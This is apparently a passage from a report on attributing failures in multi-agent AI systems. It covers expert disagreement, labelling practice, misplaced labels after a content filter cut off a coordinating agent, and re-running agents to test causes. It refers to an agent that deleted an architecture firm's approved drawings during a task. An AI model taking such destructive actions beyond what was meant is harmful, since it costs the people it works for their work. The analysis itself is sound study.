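Analysts may disagree about the step at which a failure arose even when they read the same record. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts were asked to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The researchers argue that several answers can be valid. An analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will fault a different step from one who would accept starting with code. That explains some of the disagreement, but experts can also make mistakes. They could also mark as many steps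 as they liked, so an expert who recorded more minor errors than the others would have lowered the agreement.

Agreement seems better when analysts have to choose one step, though it is far from complete. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts' first answers had an agreement score of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the component responsible, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *ReCast* (2026) had three AI models choose the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, two agreed on another 346, and people settled the remaining 384. Unanimous models can still be wrong, especially if they misread a record in the same way.

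Published labels can conceal these disagreements. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), experts discussed each uncertain case until they agreed on one "decisive" step. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their results with these labels in 88 runs. The fault they identified was at the labelled step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. Many of the differences arise because the label marks the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the first fault that led to it. The unintended deletion of the firm's approved drawings is similarly difficult to place. The table above puts it at interpretation, but an analyst could put it at delegation because the manager never said what "old" meant.

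Sometimes the available labels don't include the cause of a failure. In 26 of the collection's 58 runs by one system, a model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had given. The labels could name only an agent, and in 21 of the 25 runs the agent named was not the coordinator. Anyone who used those labels to decide what to fix would probably have started in the wrong place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) raises another concern, that the position of the labelled step can distort scores. A program that attributes failures automatically should therefore have to outperform one that guesses from position alone.

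An investigator can test a proposed cause by changing one thing and running the agent again, as Anthropic did with its security incidents. The architecture firm could repeat the task many times on a copy of its files, first using an account with narrower access and then with a clearer definition of "old exports", and count how often each change prevented the loss. This would help the firm decide what to change, even if nobody agreed which step was to blame. The firm would find it much harder to learn whether the manager would have read the plan at 9:05 if the agent had sent it to her.
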